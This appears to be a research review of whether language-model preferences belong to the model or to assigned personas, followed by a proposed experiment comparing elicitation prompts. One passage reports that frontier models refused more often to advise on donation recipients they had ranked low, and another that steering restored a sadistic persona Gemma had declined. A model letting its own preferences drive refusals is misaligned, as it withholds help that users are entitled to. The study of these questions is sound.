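Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless version on the same topic. For each task, they supplied a reply that carried it out and read the probe at the end of the reply. The table shows the average probe score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones in Gemma.

| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
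|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On text-encoder embeddings | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the probe scored harmful tasks higher, although the researchers had trained it only on the Assistant's choices. The text encoder's gap also narrowed but did not change sign, so the words of the persona prompt explain some of the change.

The reversal is clean only in this setting. When the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's message, the gap shrank towards zero in both models but did not change sign. In Qwen, it did not change sign at the end of the reply either. Qwen did show a clear reversal on political statements when the persona belonged to either party.

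In Gemma, the probe trained on the Assistant also predicted the other personas' utilities better than the Assistant's own utilities did. For the evil persona, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.243 with the persona's utilities, compared with −0.146 for the Assistant's utilities. This is evidence of shared machinery, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When the researchers trained probes on one non-Assistant persona and applied them to another, the predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the preferences of the persona in use and at 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. A single direction therefore carries some information about preferences across personas, but it is far from a universal measure of them.

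To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues used steering: they added the direction to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. The Assistant chose a given task about 99% of the time when steering favored it and about 1% when steering favored the other task. Across the six personas, the average range was 5% to 95%, and steering could even make the evil persona choose harmless tasks.

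Yet when the researchers removed the direction, Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, so it must have other ways to choose. In Qwen, where the probe predicted preferences better, steering at a comparable strength moved choices by at most about 6 percentage points. The probe also failed to transfer when the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of describing one in the prompt, and its correlation with the sadist's utilities was −0.10. The evidence for shared preference machinery therefore comes mostly from prompted personas in Gemma.

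### Splitting a pot of money

Gemma may be particularly impressionable. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, tested open models on the dictator game, including Gemma 3 at the same size. In this game, a model offers another player a share of some money. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish player would offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, but Gemma offered nothing every time.

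The researchers then assigned 60 invented personas based on US population statistics. One is a 54-year-old secretary with "Southern charm" and an occasional competitive streak. Unlike the description of the mathematician who hates writing prose, hers includes no instruction about the choice being tested.

A statistical model that included persona identity and the placement of the persona description explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma's offers, but only 1% to 6% in those of six other language models. Placement accounts for part of Gemma's figure, since moving the description between the standing instructions and the user's message changed its offer by about 18% of the pot. These percentages also leave out any effect that all personas share. If every persona had raised a model's offer from 10% to 40%, persona identity would have explained none of the variation.

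Personas sometimes changed a model's reasons more than its offer. When Mistral Small 3.1 was assigned the persona of Kathleen, an accountant, it offered 45% and explained that an experienced accountant values "fairness and balance". A researcher who read only the explanation might attribute this preference to Kathleen's profession, although the model tended to express it anyway.

Rewording the game had a larger effect. In one version, a currency trader decides how big a discount to offer an institutional buyer, and is better off offering none. The payoff structure was unchanged, but both Llama 4 models now offered no discount. Cook and colleagues found signs in the models' reasoning that the new wording made them rely less on what they had learned about the original game. The wording may also have made fairness less relevant, since few people think a trader owes such a buyer an equal share.

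The model's role changed its offer even without a persona or a new story. With the same third-person description, Mistral Small 3.1's estimated offer was about 1% of the pot when it advised "Player A" and about 44% when it acted as Player A.

Cook and colleagues also changed the models' internal states. They recorded activations for pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and used the difference between the activations as a control vector. Adding the vector moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards an even split. At extreme strengths, even Gemma became more generous. Changing internal states can thus shift a model's preference for fairness even when ordinary personas don't.

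### What a hotel room is worth

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found much larger effects when the description included what the person cared about. They used 240 pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel and prompted the model to decide for a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and other features. This is a stand-in task, because the persona describes the user whose interests the model must serve, while the model remains an assistant.

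The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight the model gave each feature and turned the weights into willingness to pay, the price increase that would cancel out a feature's appeal. For GPT-4o with no information about the user, the weight was 3.72 for access to the hotel club and −3.12 for price. These weights apply to standardized features, so a conversion to Hong Kong dollars has to include the standard deviations, which are 565.7 for price and 0.5 for club access:

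(3.72 / 3.12) × (565.7 / 0.5) ≈ HK$1,349

Describing the user greatly changed the result. The human figures come from an earlier study of hotel guests, where leisure travelers are the closest match for the student.

| User | GPT-4o's value for club access | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No description | HK$1,349 | HK$437 |
| Student traveling as cheaply as possible | HK$160 | HK$411 |
| Business traveler whose company pays for everything | HK$12,730 | HK$513 |

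The business figure can't be a realistic price for breakfast and cocktails, because no room cost more than HK$3,200. The calculation divides by the weight on price, so the result becomes huge when that weight is close to zero. If the weight on the club had stayed at 3.72, a price weight of only −0.33 would have produced the same figure. In the prompt, somebody else was paying, so GPT-4o had a good reason to neglect price.

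The student prompt had the opposite effect. GPT-4o picked the cheaper room in more than 95% of pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked it in all of them. The models seem to have treated saving money as a rule rather than a priority, whereas real students on a budget would presumably pay a little more for a refundable booking if their plans were uncertain.

Wording mattered here too. When Reusens and colleagues cut the phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access fell by roughly half in all three models they tested. Some of the inconsistent dollar judgments in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* were also about hotels.

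### Values that hardly move

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) report a finding that contrasts with these shifts in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*. They gave seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, 200 personas with random combinations of age, sex, income, religion, occupation, country and other attributes. The models answered two psychological questionnaires about values and morality on a six-point scale.

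About 60% of a model's answers to a question typically fell on a single option, whatever the persona. The ranking of values also stayed close to the ranking without a persona, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. Lee and colleagues call this stability "inertia" and attribute it to preferences built into the models.

Answers were more stable on questions about harm and fairness, where around 90% fell on two neighboring options. For loyalty, authority and purity, the figure was between 62% and 68%. In the three models for which the researchers could compare individual attributes, a persona's religion had a large effect on its tradition score. Average scores ranged from 2.48 for nonreligious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. A persona's sex had almost no effect on any value.

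Some of the evidence for inertia is weaker than it seems. Lee and colleagues drew three separate sets of 200 personas and found that the models' average answers correlated above 0.99 across the sets. But averages over large random groups would agree even if the personas had strong effects. If half the personas led a model to rate tradition at 2 and half at 6, each set would average about 4. A model that answered 4 without a persona would then appear stable, even though every persona had shifted its answer by two points.

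The concentration of individual answers doesn't have this problem, so the result for harm and fairness is more convincing, but it still doesn't show that the models resisted their personas. For example, most farm workers, widowers and Buddhists would probably agree with each other on one of the questions, whether hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person can do.

Question order also affected the scores. When the researchers shuffled the questionnaire, the score for avoiding harm fell from 0.60 above the average for the five moral concerns to 0.14 above it, and the score for authority rose from 0.54 below the average to 0.08 below it. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) reports that even irrelevant context changed the values ChatGPT expressed. For example, replacing questions about Python with questions about C++, another programming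 language, shifted its score for achievement. That result is old, but it is harder to reconcile with fixed values than any finding that a model given a mathematician persona prefers mathematics.

### Do the studies conflict?

They conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they gave the models very different information.

| Study | Whom the persona describes | What it says about the choice | Result |
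|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues | The character the model plays | Which tasks the character loves and hates | Large changes in the ranking of tasks |
| Cook and colleagues | The character the model plays | Usually nothing direct | Large effect in Gemma 3, small differences between personas in six other models |
| Reusens and colleagues | The user the model serves | Comfort at no cost, or the lowest cost | Very large changes in the value of features |
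| Lee and colleagues | The character the model plays | Usually nothing direct | Average order of values nearly unchanged |

The pattern suggests that a model changes its choice when the persona states or strongly implies a relevant preference, and otherwise mostly keeps its default. The effect of religion on tradition in Lee and colleagues' data fits this well, because religion is the one attribute with an obvious bearing on the question. As the researchers acknowledge, the effect could also reflect a stereotype, a problem shared by studies that use personas to imitate human groups.

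None of Lee and colleagues' 200 personas was described as cruel, so their experiment couldn't have shown whether a sadist would still care about harm. Gilg and colleagues' sadistic persona did change Gemma's choices, but Gemma didn't always adopt it. When they asked what makes a meaningful life, Gemma refused to play the part and described itself as a harmless AI assistant. Steering the model along the preference vector restored the sadistic persona.

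Differences between models explain some of the remaining variation in results. Gemma was the only one of the seven models in Cook and colleagues' persona test that responded strongly, and most of Gilg and colleagues' evidence about personas also comes from Gemma. A current frontier model may not be as easy to redirect, or as likely to use the same internal mechanisms for different personas.

A cleaner test would vary only how directly a persona states its priorities. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes part of this design. It uses a control with no persona and 24 personas whose prompts specify how much they care about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. Researchers can then compare the preferences they tried to induce with those they infer from the model's choices.

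### The model's preferences or the character's?

Some researchers treat the preferences as the model's own. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to rank potential donation recipients, without assigning the models a persona. Rankings from pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models gave directly. In separate conversations, the models also tended to recommend the recipients they had ranked highly, without being told to act on their preferences. They refused more often to give advice about those they had ranked low.

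The donation experiment always used the default character, the Assistant, so its results can't show whether the preferences belong to that character or to the underlying system. A disposition that persists across conversations and affects the advice people receive does look like a property of the system. Slama and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues' work as a sign that the preferences lie too deep for prompts to override.

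A stronger version of this view holds that a single underlying agent plays every persona. Gilg and colleagues reason that, if so, probes trained on different personas might all lean towards that agent's preferences. They found instead that each probe leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on, and what remained resembled the Assistant no more than it resembled several other characters. This is evidence against a hidden Assistant behind every persona, but an underlying agent with quite different preferences, or one that a linear probe can't detect, would be harder to rule out.

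On the rival view, the preferences belong to the persona. A mathematician who avoids stories and a sadist who enjoys suffering each have a fairly coherent ranking, but combining their rankings with the Assistant's produces contradictions. Gilg and colleagues argue that being a welfare subject, something for which life can go well or badly, seems to require broadly consistent preferences, so personas are better candidates than models. They don't claim that personas or models have experiences. This view allows personas to share the same machinery within a model, just as one actor can use the same memory and voice to play characters who want opposite things.

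The character view is harder to apply to preferences that training puts into the model's weights. After Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, they could describe it as having either a new default character or new preferences. Those descriptions are much harder to distinguish here than for a persona that disappears when someone deletes a paragraph from the prompt.

"Preference" may also be the wrong word for either. Cook and colleagues write that language models "don't actually want anything" and use economic preferences to describe regular behavior. A persona might then change choices simply because the model follows instructions. Gilg and colleagues offer some evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. In one case, a prompt described a character who loved mathematics and found cheese boring, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The instruction didn't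 determine how to weigh the two, but the probe still tracked how the model's preference for such tasks changed. Gilg and colleagues accept that other explanations based on instruction following remain possible.

### What the no-persona answer can serve as

If the preferences belong to the model, its answers without a persona estimate them, and a persona distorts that estimate. It would then make sense to average over many prompts, much as Lee and colleagues did, and treat the result as the model's view. But if each character has its own preferences, a sadist's answers are not a distorted version of the helpful assistant's, and an average of the two would describe neither character.

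If preferences are only regularities in behavior, the no-persona prompt is one condition among many, though it is a sensible baseline because it resembles the way many people use a chatbot. On any of the three views, a single default prompt is not enough to support a claim about what "the model" prefers.

Prompts without a persona can still differ in the role they give the model and in whom it is choosing for. With no assigned biography, Mistral Small 3.1 suggested offering 1% of the pot as an adviser but offered 44% as the player. The hotel prompt with no description still asked GPT-4o to serve a user, so the HK$1,349 may reflect a guess about a typical guest more than any taste of its own. A baseline therefore has to specify the model's role and whom it is choosing for, as well as whether it has a persona.

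## How could the three prompts be compared fairly?

Most of the evidence so far comes from related prompts, so it can only suggest what switching from the default would do. A researcher could test this directly without much difficulty by showing the same model the same 100 pairs of films under each prompt and asking for five reasons per side, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did with the default. This design is for the informant task, but it would also work for moral dilemmas.

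### Six runs instead of three

The published prompts differ in length, format and sample answers as well as framing, so running them unchanged would leave the cause of any difference in responses unclear. A fair test needs rewritten versions whose sample answers all concern films and express the same tastes. Every version should also require each reason to rest on a single preference.

Two extra prompts would separate the effect of length from the effect of grounding in values. A long default prompt would ask for a taste in two full sentences, with no values or background. A short values prompt would ask for a value and a taste in under 15 words. The invented samples below all express the same taste.

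| Prompt | Matched sample answer |
|---|---|
| Default | Drawn to slow-building tension. |
| Long default | They are drawn to stories in which the tension builds slowly and quietly from scene to scene. They enjoy long stretches in which little happens but something seems about to. |
| Short values | Values patience and enjoys slow-building tension. |
| Values-grounded | A person who values patience may be drawn to tension that builds slowly. They have learned that a reward feels much better when they have had to wait for it. |
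| Persona-sketch | They restore furniture for a living and are used to waiting weeks for results. They like tension that builds slowly, which reflects a belief that good work can't be rushed. |

The three longer samples have 30 words each. The sixth run repeats the default exactly, to show how much two identical runs differ.

Suppose a model's answers mention 40 of the tastes that real viewers have under the default prompt, 46 under the long default, 41 under the short values prompt and 47 under the values-grounded prompt. The values-grounded prompt produces seven more than the default, but the long default produces six more without mentioning values. Grounding adds only one taste at either length. Without the long default and the short values prompt, the researcher would have attributed all seven to values.

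The values-grounded prompt can keep its opening, "A person who". If this opening leads the model to different tastes, that is a real effect of the prompt. The opening is a problem only if it also distorts the measurement.

### Why raw embeddings mislead

The runs can be compared by embedding all the reasons and calculating the mean pairwise distance for each prompt, but the comparison has to account for text length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares several measures of variety, warns that no reliable conclusion is possible otherwise.

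Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show how much text length alone can change similarity scores. They cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With the BGE encoder, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, although the authors and topics hadn't changed. Similarity also rose with length under a second encoder, DeBERTa, but barely changed under a third, mpnet.

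This had already produced a false finding. An earlier study by Liu reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed far less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any link to the writer's politics or the date. The random comments reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

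Length may not be the only reason the distances between texts shrink. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) compares texts lengthened by repeating their own sentences with texts lengthened by joining unrelated sentences. The distances shrank much more when the added sentences brought in new ideas. Persona sketches that combine a job, a regret and a belief could be affected in the same way.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), however, found no correlation between embeddings and length strong enough to change similarity much across 4,410 examples. The length effect seems to depend on the encoder and the texts.

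Shared openings can also distort the comparison, because an embedding can depend more on the start of a text than on its end. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents and measured how far the embeddings moved. For one common type of encoder, an insertion a fifth as long as the document lowered the similarity to the original to 0.885 when placed at the start, but only to 0.963 at the end. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that, with one OpenAI encoder, the embedding of a whole text had a similarity of 0.87 to its beginning and 0.73 to its end.

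If short texts behave the same way, a shared opening such as "A person who" would count for more than its length suggests. A sketch that opens with furniture restoration and then mentions slow tension might count mostly as a text about furniture. Both studies concern longer texts, so the size of the effect on a one-sentence reason is unknown.

Some standard corrections would not help. Liu and Shu compare texts only within bands of similar length, but default phrases and persona sketches would rarely fall in the same band. Subtracting the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescaling the result might remove the effect of a shared opening, but Liu and Shu found that this correction can reverse a genuine effect.

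### One plain preference per reason

A better remedy is to make the texts comparable before embedding them. A language model would rewrite each reason as the one preference it expresses, in at most eight words, leaving out the person's history and any explanation. All five samples in the table would become something like "Likes slow-building tension". The default prompt's reasons must be rewritten too, because rewriting may itself make texts more alike.

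This is stricter than Yao's method of extracting opinions, which kept the original wording where possible and so left in classroom details. A drawback is that two viewers who like slow films for different reasons would count as having the same taste, so the values-grounded and persona-sketch prompts get no credit for the motives they supply. That seems right for a method that looks for qualities of films.

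People should check a sample of perhaps 100 reasons from each prompt by hand, marking whether the short version is faithful and whether it leaves out another preference. Yao's hand check looked only for wrong statements, not for missing ones. If the checkers find 5 errors in 100, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. Error rates of 2% for the default prompt and 15% for persona sketches would suggest that the reduction step is creating differences between the prompts.

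Repeating the reduction with a second model would also be worthwhile. When Yao did this with opinions, the two models' extractions from the same answer overlapped by only 57% on average, but the two sets of extractions produced almost the same ranking of the experimental conditions (rank correlation 0.986). The comparison between prompts may therefore be reliable even if individual reductions are debatable.

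Shared phrasing might survive the reduction. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) offers a way to check, which is to count repeated part-of-speech sequences and divide by the number of words. If one prompt's short versions still repeat sentence patterns far more often than another's, the reduction needs stricter instructions.

The encoder also needs to be checked, because such measures partly reflect the embedding space itself, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) points out. Yao tried two other encoders and got similar rankings of conditions over 100 questions (correlations of 0.88 to 0.96). Agreement on individual questions was weaker (0.67 to 0.78), so researchers shouldn't rely much on the result for a single pair of films.

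### How much do two identical runs differ?

The software samples reasons at a temperature of 0.7, so the default prompt would give somewhat different reasons each time it was run. Rare tastes cause most of the difference. If tastes appear at random, one that comes up three times per run on average will be missing from about 5% of runs, and one that comes up once on average will be missing from 37%.

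Yao's results suggest that this noise can be large. When the same model answered the same questions without a persona at two temperatures, about a quarter of the opinion categories in one set of answers had no close match in the other, although the two sets were almost equally varied. Suppose we run the default prompt twice, and 12 of the 50 themes in the second run are missing from the first. If 14 of the 50 themes in the values-grounded run are missing from the first default run, that is only two more than we would expect from repeating the default prompt.

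Two runs give only one estimate of the noise, which could be low by chance. Collecting reasons takes little effort, so the researcher could run the default prompt five times and compare all ten pairs of runs.

### Four outcomes

To find themes that only one prompt produces, the researcher would shuffle the short preferences from all the runs together, group them once without showing which prompt each came from, and then look up the sources. The merging step aims for about 50 themes whatever the prompt, so comparing the number of themes in each run would reveal very little. Themes that come from a single pair of films should not count, because one odd film could produce them.

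The prompts could be compared by how much the model's reasons overlap with reasons that people write. Viewers would choose between the same pairs and explain their choices, and their explanations would be reduced to themes in the same way as the model's. The researcher could then measure how many of the viewers' themes the model mentions under each prompt, and how many of the model's themes at least one viewer mentions. Splitting the viewers into two groups would show how well one group's reasons cover the other's, which is a realistic target for a model. For the informant task, this overlap is the most important outcome.

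The prompts could be compared on how independent their dimensions are. Each run would produce ten dimensions from its short preferences. The number has to be the same for every prompt because adding dimensions makes each one easier to predict from the rest. However, a prompt could score well on independence by finding qualities that few viewers care about. The most independent film dimension that Wojtowicz and colleagues found, "Survival/Stress Scenarios" (0.986), also captured the least variation of the ten.

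The researcher would leave one choice at a time out of the fit, as in the published experiments, and measure how accurately each prompt's dimensions predict it. Every prompt's dimensions would predict the same choices by the same people.

| Outcome | Favors the default | Favors an alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Themes only one prompt finds | The alternative adds no more than a second default run does | It adds clearly more, and viewers mention the new themes too |
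| Overlap with people's reasons | The default finds at least as many of the viewers' themes | The alternative finds more of them, without adding many that no viewer mentions |
| Independence | The alternative's dimensions overlap more | They overlap less and predict at least as well |
| Accuracy | The difference is no larger than between two default runs, or favors the default | The alternative predicts better by more than that |

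The values-grounded prompt must beat both the default and the long default to show that values matter. Similarly, the persona-sketch prompt should beat the values-grounded prompt if the portrait adds anything. A prompt may do well on one outcome but not another. For example, a prompt that finds new themes that viewers share but doesn't improve predictions would still help someone understand viewers, but it wouldn't help a recommendation system.

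### How many people and model calls?

Accuracy is the outcome that needs the most participants. The standardized effect, d, is the average difference in accuracy between two sets of dimensions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. For a paired, one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number of people is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

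The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.842 to the 80% chance. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, feedback from participants produced gains of 4.5 and 2.3 percentage points, with standardized effects of 0.39 and 0.17. Detecting an effect of 0.39 requires about 41 people, and detecting one of 0.17 requires about 214. A two-sided test, which could also show that an alternative prompt is worse, would need about 52 and 272 people.

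Changing the prompt may well have a smaller effect than feedback did. Dividing the gains by the standardized effects gives standard deviations of about 11.5 and 13.5 points. If the standard deviation were 12.5 points, a one-point gain would be a standardized effect of 0.08, and detecting it would require about 966 people. Fewer people might be needed if the two sets of dimensions usually lead to the same predictions, because the difference would then vary less between people.

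The comparison could start with the data already released from the two experiments. With about 450 people in each, the test could detect a gain of about 1.5 points under the same assumptions. But participants learned the default prompt's named dimensions in the practice rounds, which may have influenced how they chose. Any advantage for the default would need to be confirmed with new participants whose practice rounds don't mention any qualities.

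Adding participants can't make up for running each prompt too few times. A study with a thousand participants could show convincingly that one set of dimensions predicts better than another, but the difference could still come from a lucky run rather than the prompt.

For 100 films and ten dimensions, the model calls would be roughly as follows:

| Step | Calls per run | Calls for six runs |
|---|---|---|
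| Collecting reasons | 100 | 600 |
| Reducing each reason to one preference | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Scoring films on the dimensions | 30,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 31,100 | 186,600 |

Merging and condensing would add relatively few calls. The scoring figure allows for 30 comparisons per film on each dimension, in both orders. With 300 moral dilemma actions, scoring would take 540,000 calls over six runs. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that a complete run takes about four hours per domain on four high-end graphics processors, so six runs would take about a day.

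The first two outcomes don't need scoring, so a researcher could begin with the 6,600 calls for collecting and reducing reasons, and go on to scoring only if an alternative prompt produces themes that viewers share but the default misses. The software can also rate each film directly on a scale from 0 to 5, which cuts scoring to 1,000 calls per run. Wojtowicz and colleagues found these ratings less reliable, but they would be good enough for a trial run.

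### Asking the model for its own choice

When the task asks for the model's own preferences, the main outcome is whether its choices change with the framing. In every version, the model should choose before it gives a reason, because writing about values first could alter the choice. The persona-sketch prompt has no exact equivalent in this task. The model could describe the outlook behind its choice, but assigning it a persona would produce that character's choice instead of the Assistant's.

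Each pair should appear in both orders, with results reported separately for each order, because a model that always picks the first film would choose the drama half the time on average, just like a model with no preference. Mazeika and colleagues took ten samples in each order. At that rate, 100 pairs would take 2,000 calls per framing.

Neutral answers and refusals need their own counts. Suppose that under the default prompt a model picks the drama 60 times in 100 and the parody 40 times. Under the values-grounded prompt, it picks the drama 30 times and the parody 10 times, and says it has no preference the other 60 times. If the researcher drops the neutral answers, the drama's share rises from 60% to 75%, even though the model chose it half as often. This could easily happen, since the models that Mahajan and colleagues tested often gave neutral answers when the prompt allowed them.

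Repeated samples make the estimate for each pair more precise, but they don't add new pairs. With 20 samples per pair, a model that chooses at random will typically be about 11 percentage points from an even split on each one. The researcher should therefore average the samples for each pair and compare the framings across the 100 pairs. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would make a chance difference look like strong evidence.
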